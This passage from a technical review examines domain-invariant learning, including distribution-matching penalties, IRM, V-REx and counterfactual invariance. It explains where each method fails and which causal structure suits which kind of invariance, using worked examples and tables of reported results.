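These penalties all compare whole domains without regard to class. *Transfer Adaptation Learning* (2019), a survey, reports the objection that a single domain classifier ignores the separate clusters within each distribution. An encoder could satisfy such a penalty by mapping one hospital's ill patients to the same region of feature space as another hospital's healthy patients.

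Class-conditional versions avoid this by comparing ill patients only with ill patients and healthy patients only with healthy ones. C-DANN's domain classifier takes the class into account, and class-conditional MMD averages within each class. In domain adaptation, both have to rely on the model's own class predictions for the target domain, which may be wrong.

| Method | What it compares between domains | What a perfect match guarantees |
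|---|---|---|
| MMD with a Gaussian kernel | Mean embeddings | Marginal invariance |
| CORAL | Covariances | Equal covariances only |
| DANN | How well a classifier can identify the domain | Marginal invariance, if the domain classifier is flexible enough |
| C-DANN, or MMD by class | The same quantities, within each class | Class-conditional invariance, with the same proviso for C-DANN |

None of these methods directly enforces predictive invariance.

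### A perfect match that ruins the classifier

Zhao and colleagues use a one-dimensional example to show how much can go wrong. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 above −1/2. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 3/2. A classifier that outputs 1 between −1/2 and 3/2, and 0 elsewhere, is perfect in both domains.

Now suppose the encoder adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both domains are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their features match perfectly. But the label is 1 in the upper half of this interval for the source and in the lower half for the target. Any prediction at a given point is therefore right in one domain and wrong in the other. The source and target errors sum to 1 for every classifier, so a classifier that is perfect in the source is always wrong in the target.

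The theorem of Ben-David and colleagues still holds, because the joint error λ has risen from 0 to 1. For classifiers that output 1 inside an interval and 0 outside it, the source error before the shift is 0, d is 1 (the domains do not overlap) and λ is 0. After the shift, the source error is still 0, but d is 0 and λ is 1. The bound is 1 in both cases, but after matching it comes from λ, which developers can't measure, instead of d, which they can.

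Unequal label frequencies do not explain the failure, since half the labels are 1 in each domain. An encoder that mapped each target input x to 2 − x would avoid it, because the features would match just as well and matched features would have the same label. But source error and divergence would be zero under either encoder, so both would do equally well on the training objective. Class-conditional matching would penalise the bad encoder if it used true target labels, but if it used the model's own predictions as labels, it would find a perfect match for the bad encoder too.

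The blood marker from hospitals A and B is a milder case. It is equally common in both, so a model that uses only this marker has no divergence to remove. A rule that predicts illness for patients without the marker is wrong 20% of the time in B and 60% of the time in A. No rule based on the marker has error rates in the two hospitals that sum to less than 0.7.

Zhao and colleagues propose a bound that replaces λ with the average difference between the two domains' labelling rules, measured on the features. If the features have predictive invariance, this difference is zero, so matching the distributions and keeping the source error low are enough.

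In domain generalisation, if two training domains were mismatched in this way, no classifier could fit the labels of both, so the mismatch would show up as training error. A mismatch with the new domain would not, because training includes no data from it, so its features can still fall where the classifier gives the wrong answer.

### Lost information and partial overlap

*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) shows that this kind of failure can occur even under covariate shift, where P(Y|X) is the same in both domains. An encoder can discard the information that kept the relationship between inputs and labels stable.

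A version of their example uses two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and a label that is 1 whenever x₂ is positive. Source inputs lie only in the upper-left and lower-right quarters of the square, and target inputs only in the other two. Each coordinate on its own has the same distribution in both domains. In the source, x₂ is positive exactly when x₁ is negative, so an encoder that keeps only x₁ allows perfect predictions there, but the same rule is always wrong in the target. An encoder that keeps only x₂ would allow perfect predictions in both domains, but without target labels the two encoders look equally good.

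Johansson and colleagues also prove that restricting a model to a given representation can never increase d, the largest disagreement, or reduce λ, the best joint error, because it leaves fewer classifiers to choose from. Reducing d therefore need not reduce the bound.

They go on to argue that identical distributions are often unnecessary. If the source contains enough examples of everything that occurs in the target, developers can give more weight to the types of example that are common there. Their own bound on the target loss has three parts:

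- the reweighted source loss;
- a penalty for regions that the source barely covers and where the target is denser;
- the extra loss in the target from information that the encoder discarded.

Only the first two can be measured without target labels, so the blind spot remains, but the bound no longer penalises harmless differences. MMD can be larger for a harmless difference than for a harmful one. In two artificial problems, it was larger for a source that covered its target completely than for two domains that overlapped only partly. The new coverage penalty was 0 for the complete coverage and 0.33 for the partial overlap.

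To test this, Johansson and colleagues trained DANN on MNIST handwritten digits and removed more and more digit classes from the target. The source still covered everything in the target, so ordinary training should have worked well, but DANN got steadily worse as they removed classes. They repeated the test with a target of digits printed over photographs, where previous studies had found that unlabelled target data raised accuracy from over 55% to over 80%. DANN helped while the class frequencies were similar, but as more classes were removed it eventually did no better than ordinary training.

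A new classifier fitted to DANN's frozen features with target labels did almost as well as a model trained fully on labelled target data. DANN had therefore kept most of the information about the digits in this experiment, but encoded it in a way that led the source classifier to misclassify them.

### How strong should the penalty be?

Stronger penalties can do more damage. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) varied the weight of a class-conditional matching penalty on PACS, a dataset of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They trained on three domains, tested on the fourth, and measured how well a probe could identify the training domain within each class.

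| Weight of the penalty | Feature distance between domains | Domain probe accuracy (%) | Target accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.055 | 93.4 | 89.2 |
| 0.001 | 0.026 | 92.5 | 89.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.025 | 89.5 | **91.7** |
| 0.1 | 0.022 | 80.1 | 89.2 |
| 1 | 0.021 | 75.5 | 84.1 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 34.6 | 16.1 |

At the largest weight, the probe's accuracy is close to 33%, which is chance for three domains, but target accuracy is only 16.1%, close to the 14% expected from guessing among seven classes. Target accuracy peaks at a weight of 0.01, where the probe still identifies the domain 89.5% of the time. So the penalty helped while removing very little domain information, and a developer who raised the weight until the probe fell to chance would have ruined the model's accuracy. The sweep covers only one target domain, so the best weight may differ for others, but the drop in accuracy at the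 largest weight is far too large to be noise.

Nguyen and colleagues also argue that the problem grows with the number of training domains. Each new domain adds conditions that the features must satisfy, so the maximum label information that perfectly invariant features can hold never rises and may fall. The theorem is sound, but it does not show whether this loss matters. Discarding a feature that works in only some training domains reduces label information, but the model is better off without that feature if it also fails in the new domain.

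One test of the argument used coloured, rotated digits, where colour is a misleading clue to the label. The number of domains rose from 3 to 17 while the total amount of training data stayed fixed. With a weak penalty, CORAL's accuracy rose from 51% to a peak of 72% at nine domains, then fell to 69%. With a penalty 500 times stronger, it peaked at 68% and fell to 60%. The steeper fall under the strong penalty supports the argument. However, the comparison includes no ordinarily trained model, so some of the decline may have come from having fewer examples per domain.

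### Aligning only some of the domains

Nguyen and colleagues' remedy, MESSI, matches features only across domains that seem to share them. A shared encoder feeds six small networks, called experts, and a router sets how much each expert contributes to the prediction for each image. For every expert, class and pair of domains, MESSI weights the matching penalty by how much of that class the router sends to that expert in both domains. For example, one expert could match horses between photos and paintings without having to match them to sketches.

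The selection is softer than the name "subset-shared" suggests. If the weights use the standard logistic function, as the notation indicates, a pair that the router never sends to an expert still gets a weight of 0.25, while a pair that it always sends there gets at most 0.96.

MESSI did better than ordinary training (ERM) with the same pretrained image encoder on four standard benchmarks. It also did better than GMoE, an earlier network with experts but no matching penalty.

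| Accuracy on new domains (%) | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.2 | 72.2 | 42.0 | 47.3 | 61.9 |
| GMoE | 87.3 | 73.5 | 48.2 | 47.8 | 64.2 |
| MESSI | **90.9** | **76.1** | **49.3** | **48.6** | **66.2** |

With an older encoder, matching all the domains with CORAL did worse on the same benchmarks than ordinary training without matching, averaging 58.1% against 59.8%.

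Much of MESSI's gain over ERM comes from its architecture. On PACS, MESSI beat ERM by 4.7 points, and the same network with experts but no matching gained 2.9 points, scoring 89.1%. Matching every pair of domains lowered the score to 87.1%. Selective matching avoided most of this drop, scoring 89.0%, but it raised accuracy above the no-matching network only when combined with extra losses that make the router decisive and balanced, which brought the score to 90.9%.

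A control that matched randomly chosen pairs scored 87.0%, but its weights correlated almost perfectly with those of full matching, so the comparison provides little evidence that the router chooses well. MESSI also takes about six times as long to train as GMoE. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the router may fail to find useful groups when there are few training domains or some classes are rare.

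### A bound in favour of matching

Wang and colleagues defend matching with a new bound for domain generalisation. They divide features into those with the same distribution in every domain, those that match across the training domains but change in some new domain, and those that already vary among the training domains. Apart from constants, the loss in a new domain is at most the sum of five terms:

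- the average loss on the training domains;
- the distance from the new domain to the range that the training domains cover, measured on the features that vary among them;
- the largest distance between two training domains, measured on the same features;
- the model's reliance on features that match only across the training domains;
- the difference between the labelling rules of the training domains and the new one.

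They prove that perfect matching makes both distances zero. Data augmentation, which alters training examples to imitate additional domains, can reduce the model's reliance on features that match only in training, and in their analysis never increases it. They conclude that the two methods are complementary, even though matching makes the training domains more alike and augmentation makes them more varied.

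The result depends on the strong assumption that features with the same distribution in every domain fully determine the label. If the labelling rule is also the same everywhere, each label must occur at the same rate in every domain. Together, these assumptions exclude the conflict between prediction and marginal invariance. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the first assumption may fail when labels depend on domain-specific cues.

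Their definition of matching also requires only that the training domains have identical feature distributions, so an encoder that outputs a constant would satisfy it. The theorem therefore guarantees that two terms disappear, but not that the total falls. Matching can raise the training loss or, as in the example of Zhao and colleagues, make the labelling rules differ more between domains. It can also make a feature that varied across the training domains match only in those domains, which moves the problem to another term.

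The experiments give matching some support. Wang and colleagues combined a matching penalty with MixStyle, an augmentation method that blends the visual styles of images from different domains. On most target domains from three image collections, the combination had a smaller gap between target error and training error than either method alone or a model trained with neither. This measure can overstate the benefit of matching, though, because a method that raises the training error narrows the gap even if it does not improve predictions on the target domain.

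Matching made no clear difference on several targets. When photos were the new domain in PACS, it widened the gap and considerably raised the training error. Wang and colleagues suspect that matching disrupted information about the categories. This may also explain why accuracy collapsed under the heaviest penalty in Nguyen and colleagues' PACS experiment.

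## How are features found whose relation to the outcome stays the same?

Some methods look for features with predictive invariance, meaning that patients with the same feature values have the same risk in every hospital, rather than matching distributions. Most rely on an idea from causal inference. A model that predicts an outcome from all of its direct causes should stay correct when other things change, as long as nothing interferes with the outcome itself. This does not hold for a model that predicts a disease from its effects, because a new treatment or instrument can change the effects without changing the disease.

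### Testing every subset of variables

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turn this idea into a procedure called invariant causal prediction:

1. Take a subset of the measured variables and fit a linear regression of the outcome on them.
2. Test whether the coefficients and the distribution of the errors are the same in every domain.
3. Repeat this for every subset, including the empty one, and keep the subsets that pass.
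4. Report only the variables that all of these subsets share.

Suppose that age and salt intake raise blood pressure, and that high blood pressure thickens the wall of the heart. In hospital A, older patients eat more salt. In hospital B, a dietary programme has removed this link. In standardised units:

salt = age + noise in A, and unrelated to age in B, with the same variance of 2
blood pressure = age + salt + noise
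heart wall = blood pressure + noise

Age and each noise term have a variance of 1. With three variables there are eight subsets to test.

| Variables used | Coefficients in A | Coefficients in B | Unexplained variance (A / B) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 6 / 4 | Fails |
| Age | 2 | 1 | 2 / 3 | Fails |
| Salt | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 / 2 | Fails |
| Heart wall | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.86 / 0.80 | Fails |
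| Age, salt | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 / 1 | **Passes** |
| Age, heart wall | 0.67, 0.67 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.67 / 0.75 | Fails |
| Salt, heart wall | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.33, 0.67 | 0.60 / 0.67 | Fails |
| All three | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | **Passes** |

The two subsets that pass share age and salt, the true causes. Step 4 excludes heart wall thickness. Adding it would halve the unexplained variance in both hospitals, but the rule would then fail at a hospital where a drug prevents the thickening.

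If each test wrongly rejects a stable subset at most 5% of the time, the procedure has at most a 5% chance of reporting any variable that is not a cause. This holds because the full set of true causes is one of the subsets tested, and if it passes, the variables shared by all passing subsets can't include anything outside it. The guarantee assumes that the domains do not differ in anything that acts directly on the outcome, and that no hidden variable affects both the outcome and its causes.

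The drawback is that the procedure often returns an empty list. The heart wall alone only narrowly fails the test, so with a small sample the test might not reject it. That subset shares no features with age and salt, so the final list would be empty. The list is also almost always empty if there is only one domain.

The number of subsets doubles with each variable, so 30 variables give over a billion. Peters and colleagues suggest screening the variables first or limiting the size of the subsets. Images pose a more basic problem, because no subset of pixels causes a diagnosis.

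### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, extend the idea to features that a network learns from raw inputs. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for an encoder φ such that one classifier w is the best possible in every training domain. If Rᵢ is the average loss in domain i, the problem is to

minimise Σᵢ Rᵢ(w∘φ) over φ and w,
such that, for every i, no other classifier w′ gives a lower Rᵢ(w′∘φ).

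For the usual losses, the best classifier outputs the average outcome among examples with the same features, so the condition requires this average to be the same in every domain. For a yes-or-no outcome, this requirement is predictive invariance. For numerical outcomes, it is weaker than the condition of Peters and colleagues, because it allows the amount of noise in the outcome to vary between domains.

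The problem has two levels, since checking a single encoder means finding the best classifier for each domain. Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a practical version, IRMv1. The encoder now outputs the prediction itself, and the classifier is just a number w that multiplies the prediction and stays fixed at 1:

minimise Σᵢ [Rᵢ(φ) + γ · (dRᵢ(w·φ)/dw at w = 1)²].

If scaling all the predictions up or down would reduce the loss in some domain, the derivative for that domain is not zero, which adds a penalty. With the squared loss ½(wφ − Y)², the derivative at w = 1 is the average of φ² minus the average of φY.

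### Coloured MNIST

The best-known test of IRM uses the MNIST digits. Arjovsky and colleagues labelled the digits 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other, then flipped 25% of the labels at random. They assigned red to one class and green to the other, and coloured the images so that colour matched the resulting label for 80% of images in one training domain and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test domain. So in training, colour predicted the label better than the digit did.

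Coding the labels and colours as +1 and −1 shows how the penalty should work. A model that predicts c times the colour has a derivative of c² − 0.6c in the first domain and c² − 0.8c in the second. The best c is 0.6 in the first and 0.8 in the second, so only c = 0 avoids the penalty in both. A model that predicts c times the digit's class avoids it with c = 0.5, because the digit matches the label 75% of the time in both domains.

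| Accuracy (%) | Training domains | Test domain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible without colour | 75 | 75 |

IRM lost much of its training accuracy but performed nearly as well as the model that never saw colour. However, *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) points out that Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRM's settings partly by accuracy in the test domain, which developers could not do in practice. In a version of the task where models were selected using only training domains, IRM scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0%.

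The experiment also can't distinguish between kinds of invariance. The digits and labels have the same frequencies in all three domains, so matching features within each class could in principle solve the task equally well, as Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge.

### Equalising the losses

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, propose a simpler penalty, V-REx, on the variance of the losses across the m training domains:

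minimise Σᵢ Rᵢ(φ) + γ · Var(R₁, …, Rₘ).

In Coloured MNIST, a rule based on colour is wrong for 20% of the images in one training domain and 10% in the other, while a rule based on the digit is wrong for 25% in both. V-REx with a large γ favours the digit rule, despite its higher error rate, because that rate is the same in both domains. With the settings that Arjovsky and colleagues used for IRM, V-REx scored 68.7% in the test domain.

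Krueger and colleagues also made some classes, digits or shades of colour rarer in one training domain than the other. V-REx beat IRM in all three variants. But neither method was reliable when the imbalance was strong. In a random search over 340 settings, IRM never beat chance at the strongest imbalances, while V-REx did so in 2% to 24% of trials, depending on the variant.

V-REx assumes that the right predictor would be equally accurate in every domain. If one hospital records diagnoses less carefully than another, even the right predictor will have a higher loss at the less careful hospital, and V-REx can reduce the difference only by making predictions worse at the more careful one. In simulations with this kind of unequal noise, V-REx performed poorly and IRM did well.

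### How many training domains are enough?

Two domains were enough for Coloured MNIST because it has only one spurious feature. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies a model with many spurious features. The outcome y is +1 or −1. The invariant features are normally distributed around y·μ, with the same μ in every domain, and the spurious features are normally distributed around y·μᵢ, where μᵢ differs between domains. The input is a mixture of all these features.

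Suppose the brightness and contrast of a scan are spurious features, each with a variance of 1. In training hospital A their averages are y and 2y, where y is the outcome, and in training hospital B they are 2y and y. Each feature alone has a different relation to the outcome in the two hospitals, so IRM would reject it. But their sum averages 3y in both, with the same variance, so its relation to the outcome is the same in both. IRM would use the sum, since it lowers the training loss. At a new hospital where the averages are −y and −2y, the sum would point to the wrong diagnosis.

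A third training hospital, where both averages are y, would expose the problem, because the sum would then average 2y. In general, a method can choose one weight for each spurious feature, and each training domain adds one equation that the weights must satisfy. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, if the input is a linear mixture, IRM finds the best invariant predictor when there are more training domains than spurious features. With as many or fewer domains, its best solution uses spurious features, though both results have exceptional cases. A model with 500 spurious features would therefore need at least 501 training hospitals.

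When the spurious features are informative enough, a predictor that uses only them can satisfy the condition set by invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and make fewer training errors than the best invariant predictor.

### Solutions that look invariant only near the training data

When the input is a nonlinear mixture of the features, as images presumably are, even a large number of domains may not help. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct an encoder that does almost exactly what IRM asks for in training and fails elsewhere:

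- Draw a ball around the average spurious features of each class in each training domain, large enough to contain nearly all the training examples.
- Inside the balls, output only the invariant features.
- Outside them, output all the features, including the spurious ones.

They combine this encoder with the classifier that ERM would choose. Inside the balls, the predictions are those of the best invariant predictor, so IRMv1's penalty comes only from training examples outside. With many spurious features, these examples are extremely rare, because in high dimensions nearly all normally distributed points lie at about the same distance from their mean. For 1,000 spurious features and balls with a radius about 22% larger than this typical distance, at most about 3 in 100 trillion examples fall outside, by the theorem, so no real dataset could reveal how this predictor differs from the best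 invariant one.

In a new domain whose average is far enough from those of the training domains, nearly every example falls outside the balls, where the model makes the same predictions as ERM. If the relation between the spurious features and the outcome also reverses strongly enough, the model is wrong more than 97% of the time. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend the result to V-REx and similar penalties.

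This proves that a bad solution exists, but not that training would find it. A real network may well learn something smoother. But the IRMv1 objective barely favours the good solution over the bad one, so any success must come from something else, such as the architecture or the way training proceeds.

### When the penalty accepts the wrong predictor

IRMv1 can also fail with one spurious feature, unlimited data and any number of domains. Kamath and colleagues reduce Coloured MNIST to two yes-or-no inputs, the digit's class and its colour. In their example, the digit's class matches the label 90% of the time in every domain. The colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training domain, 75% in the other and 10% in the test domain.

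Suppose the model outputs a when the digit and colour both indicate +1, and b when the digit indicates +1 but the colour indicates −1. In the mirrored cases it outputs −a and −b. If β is the share of images whose colour does not match the label, the derivative in IRMv1 is zero when

(0.9 − 0.8β)a² + (0.1 + 0.8β)b² = (0.9 − β)a + (β − 0.1)b.

There are exactly four solutions that work in both training domains:

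- a = b = 0, which ignores the input;
- a = b = 0.8, which uses only the digit and is truly invariant;
- a = 0.956 and b = 0.294, which uses both the digit and the colour;
- a = 0.294 and b = 0.956, which uses colour in the opposite direction.

Both sides of the equation are linear in β, so a pair that solves it for two values of β solves it for all of them. More training domains therefore can't rule out the last two solutions. Training with IRMv1 and a very large γ gives the third solution, because that solution has the lowest training loss.

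| Squared loss | Colour matches 80% (training) | Colour matches 75% (training) | Colour matches 10% (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Digit only (a = b = 0.8) | 0.18 | 0.18 | **0.18** |
| IRMv1, very large γ | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The predictor IRMv1 selects is not invariant even across the training domains. Among images with an output of 0.294, the average label is 0.38 in one training domain and 0.50 in the other. The full IRM condition would reject this predictor, but IRMv1 only tests whether multiplying all the outputs by the same number would lower the loss, and here it would not. In the test domain, half of the images with an output of 0.956 do not have the predicted label, although that output should indicate near certainty.

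This harms the model's confidence but not its accuracy. ERM, the digit-only model and the IRMv1 model all give the same yes-or-no answers, which are right 90% of the time in every domain. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on images with these proportions, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss. IRMv1's disadvantage was clearer in a network that processed digit and colour separately.

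Sampling error creates the opposite problem. In another example with three training domains, the strict version of the penalty gave the digit-only predictor. When Kamath and colleagues shifted the match rates by at most half a percentage point, as a finite sample might, the same penalty gave the predictor that always outputs 0.

*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports what looks like the same collapse in practice. On two versions of Coloured MNIST, IRMv1 had a training and test loss of 0.69, the same as a model that gives each class a 50% probability for every image. On one version, a different optimisation method lowered IRMv1's test loss to 0.47, compared with 0.73 for ERM and 0.24 for an ideal model. So some of IRMv1's failures come from the optimisation rather than the objective.

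### When the invariant features determine the label

In Coloured MNIST, colour depends on the flipped label, so it contains information about the label that the digit does not. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) argue in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that this is not true of most datasets labelled by people. For example, the shape of a cow determines the label "cow", and the field behind it adds no information. On a version of Coloured MNIST where the digit likewise determines the label and colour adds no information, IRM did no better than ERM.

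Suppose the label equals an invariant feature x₁, which is 0 or 1, and a spurious feature x₂, also 0 or 1 in training, matches x₁ for most training examples. The rules "predict 1 if x₁ is above 0.5" and "predict 1 if x₁ + 0.5x₂ is above 0.75" are both right for every training example. A rule with no errors is optimal in every training domain, so both satisfy IRM's condition if the loss is the error rate. But if x₂ is 10 in a new domain, the second rule always predicts 1. Adding training domains where x₂ is 0 or 1 would not rule it out, because it would make no errors in them either.

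Ahuja and colleagues add an information bottleneck, which favours representations that hold less information about the input. If x₂ matches x₁ 90% of the time, the score x₁ + 0.5x₂ takes four values and has an entropy of 1.47 bits, while x₁ alone has 1 bit. Both predict the outcome perfectly, so the bottleneck favours x₁.

Combining the information bottleneck with IRM's condition provably works in linear models, whether or not the invariant features determine the label. For classification, the proof assumes that the invariant features in a new domain stay within the range of values seen in training. Without this assumption, no algorithm can guarantee good predictions, because many rules fit the training data equally well but disagree outside that range. The bottleneck also works only if using the spurious feature requires extra information. A model could still rely on a simple background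 instead of a complicated shape if the background predicted the training labels perfectly.

### When the invariant features change distribution

*Weighted Risk Invariance* (Wong, Gleason and colleagues, 2024) addresses a different weakness. Smoking may affect the risk of lung cancer in the same way at every hospital, but some hospitals have more smokers. If the outcome is harder to predict for smokers, even the right model will have unequal losses across hospitals, and V-REx will penalise it.

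The genetic marker from hospitals A and B has this problem. A model that predicts illness only for carriers is wrong for 20% of carriers and 10% of other patients in both hospitals. One in seven patients in A carries the marker, compared with four in seven in B, so the model's error rate is 11.4% in A and 15.7% in B. V-REx would treat this difference as a sign that the marker is spurious.

Weighted risk invariance compares the losses after reweighting the patients so that the invariant features are equally common. If each carrier in A counts four times and each non-carrier counts as half, the weighted error rate in A is also 15.7%. Unlike reweighting by outcome, reweighting by the marker leaves the carriers' risk at 80%.

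The weights depend on how common the invariant features are, but these features are not known in advance. Wong and colleagues therefore alternate between estimating the distribution of the invariant features and training the predictor. They also have to exclude useless solutions, such as giving every patient a weight of zero, which makes all the losses equal for any predictor.

For linear regression, they prove that a model with equal weighted losses across the training domains must ignore the spurious features, if those domains outnumber the spurious features and differ enough. Weighting therefore solves the problem of unequal difficulty, but it still requires as many domains as IRM does in the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues. The proof also assumes the correct weights are known, so it does not show that the alternating procedure will find them.

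Even truly invariant predictors can differ in how well they generalise. Kamath and colleagues construct two features that each have a stable relation to the outcome, but one of them is informative for more examples in the training domains than in some new domains. IRM chooses that feature because it gives a lower training loss, although the other gives a lower loss in the worst new domain.

### Do the penalties work in large networks?

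Large networks can fit every training example, including the mislabelled ones, which creates a further problem for both penalties. With the squared loss, φ then equals Y throughout the training data, so the loss is zero in every domain. The derivative in IRMv1 and the variance in V-REx are therefore zero too, whether the network used the digit or the colour. The penalties can still influence which solution training reaches, but only before the fit becomes perfect.

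*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) concludes that IRMv1 does not reliably achieve invariance and can overfit by relying on spurious features. It proposes a modified penalty and reports improvements over existing methods in small simulations and in networks with more parameters than they need to fit the data.

*DivIL* (2025) describes the opposite error, which it calls over-invariance. Invariance penalties may also discard features whose relation to the outcome is stable, especially weaker ones, when there are too few varied training domains. If a penalty removes both stable and unstable features, increasing its weight does not necessarily make the model more reliable, and a developer without data from the new domain cannot directly tell which kind it has removed.

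## Which kind of invariance fits which cause of the shift?

Marginal, class-conditional and predictive invariance usually conflict, so developers have to choose between them. The right choice depends on how the data were generated, especially on whether the outcome causes the input or the input causes the outcome. For example, a disease changes how a scan looks, so the outcome causes the input, whereas the text of a product review affects whether readers mark it as helpful, so the input causes the outcome.

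A model that predicts helpfulness should probably not change its answer when someone edits "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!". Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turn this kind of stress test into a definition. Let S be an attribute that should not affect predictions, such as the sentiment of a review. Let X(s) be the input as it would have been if S had been s and nothing else had changed. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to S if

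f(X(s)) = f(X(s′)) for all values s and s′.

Ordinary data never contain both versions of the same review, so developers can't check this directly. They can check an independence condition that follows from it, but the condition differs between the two causal structures.

### From causal graph to independence condition

A counterfactually invariant predictor can use only C, the part of the input that S does not affect. S and the outcome Y may be associated even if neither causes the other. One reason is confounding, where a common cause affects both. For example, people who buy books may write more cheerful reviews and also mark more reviews as helpful. The other reason is selection, where some combinations of S and Y are more likely to enter the dataset. For example, a collection of films with at least 100 reviews might include only the best horror films but romantic comedies of every quality.

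If the outcome causes the input, C is connected to S only through Y. Suppose fans of romantic comedies give higher ratings than fans of horror. Reviews of romantic comedies then contain more praise overall, but among reviews with the same rating, the amount of praise does not depend on the genre. The predictor must therefore satisfy f(X) ⊥ S | Y, which is class-conditional invariance with S in place of the domain.

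If the input causes the outcome and the association comes from confounding, C and S are independent overall, so the condition is marginal invariance, f(X) ⊥ S. But C and S can be dependent within a class. Suppose all book reviews are positive, all others are negative, and half of each group is detailed. Detail is then marginally invariant. If readers mark a review as helpful when it is detailed or about a book, all the helpful negative reviews are detailed, but only half of the helpful positive ones are. A class-conditional penalty would therefore discourage the model from using detail, which is the feature it should use.

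If the input causes the outcome and the association comes from selection, C is again connected to S only through Y, and the condition is class-conditional. This case also requires that the rest of the input contains no further information about the outcome once C and S are known.

These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. In the example, a model could predict "helpful" for detailed positive reviews and brief negative ones. It would satisfy marginal invariance because it predicts "helpful" for half of each group, yet changing the sentiment of any review would reverse the prediction.

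Counterfactual invariance can also be too strict. Suppose a symptom appears only in ill patients over 60. It proves illness in every hospital, but a predictor invariant to age can't use it.

### Imposing the wrong condition

Veitch and colleagues tested the theory by training BERT, a language model, to classify text. They added an MMD penalty on the difference in predictions between values of S, either overall (marginal) or within each class (class-conditional).

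A synthetic test used clothing reviews in which common words such as "the" carried one of two meaningless suffixes, and the suffix correlated with the rating. The rating causes the text, so the class-conditional penalty is the appropriate one according to the theory. Swapping the suffixes changed 1.4% of predictions with the best class-conditional penalty and 2.8% with the best marginal one. A strong marginal penalty could also make the predicted probabilities stable, but it greatly reduced accuracy.

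They then used sentiment as S in two tasks with real reviews. One was to predict helpfulness, where the text causes the outcome. The other was to predict whether the product had a "Clothing" tag, where the outcome causes the text. When they swapped positive and negative adjectives, the penalty that matched the causal structure made predictions more stable in both tasks. In the clothing task, the marginal penalty made predictions less stable than no penalty.

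The matching penalties also helped when the link between sentiment and label changed. The two agreed in 30% of training examples. When this rose to 80% in the test data, the ordinary helpfulness model did worse than chance. Models with the matching penalty were much more stable, though they lost some accuracy on data like the training data.

The researchers created these links by selecting examples or by setting different helpfulness thresholds for positive and negative reviews. The tests therefore support the theory where its assumptions hold, but do not show how often those assumptions hold in practice. In a third dataset, MNLI, the link arose naturally. MNLI contains pairs of sentences, and words such as "not" are a misleading clue that the two sentences contradict each other. Annotators received a label and wrote a sentence to fit it, so the outcome causes the text. As the theory predicts,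 the class-conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy on the worst combination of label and negation, while the marginal penalty did not help.

### Sorting methods by the shift they suit

Developers often know which domain an example comes from but not which attributes are spurious. Wang and Veitch extend the theory to this case. They assume that the distribution of an unobserved common cause of S and Y changes between domains, while all the causal relationships stay the same. They prove that every causal graph that fits this assumption belongs to one of three families. In each family, a counterfactually invariant representation satisfies a different kind of invariance.

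| Causal structure | Example | Invariance | Suitable methods | Performance in a new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome causes the stable features | Eye disease and a photo of the retina | Class-conditional | C-DANN, MMD by class | Changes only with class frequencies |
| The stable features cause the outcome, which the common cause also affects directly | Review text and helpfulness | Marginal | DANN, MMD, CORAL | No guarantee without further assumptions |
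| The stable features cause the outcome, and the common cause acts through them | Disease and a mixture of its causes and effects | Predictive | Invariant causal prediction, IRM | The same predictor is best everywhere |

Wang and Veitch point out that most benchmark tasks belong to the first family, although many of the methods researchers test on them enforce marginal invariance. This may partly explain why those methods do poorly, but it can't be the whole explanation, since C-DANN also did poorly in the tests by Yeom and colleagues.

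Wang and Veitch showed how much the causal structure matters in a small experiment on the two-input version of Coloured MNIST from Kamath and colleagues, where the inputs are the digit's shape and its colour. Shape matched the label 75% of the time in every domain. Colour matched it 80% to 95% of the time in four training domains, but 10% in the test domain. The classes also had different frequencies in the training domains.

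When the label caused the shape, IRMv1 gave a model that predicted +1 only if shape and colour both indicated +1. Such a model would be right for about 43% of test examples. Rebalancing the classes before applying IRMv1 gave a model that relied almost entirely on shape and reached the best possible accuracy, 75%. When the shape caused the label, IRMv1 found the right model without rebalancing, but with rebalancing it gave a model that always output 0. As with the genetic marker, rebalancing makes a stable relationship unstable. Shape then matches the label about 61% of the time in two training domains and 72% in the other two.

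Data augmentation suits all three families. Developers get counterfactual invariance directly if they can produce every variation in S without changing anything relevant to the outcome, and train the model to represent every version the same way. In practice, they rarely know every spurious attribute, and some alterations change the outcome, as recolouring a bird can turn it into another species.

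### Core and style features

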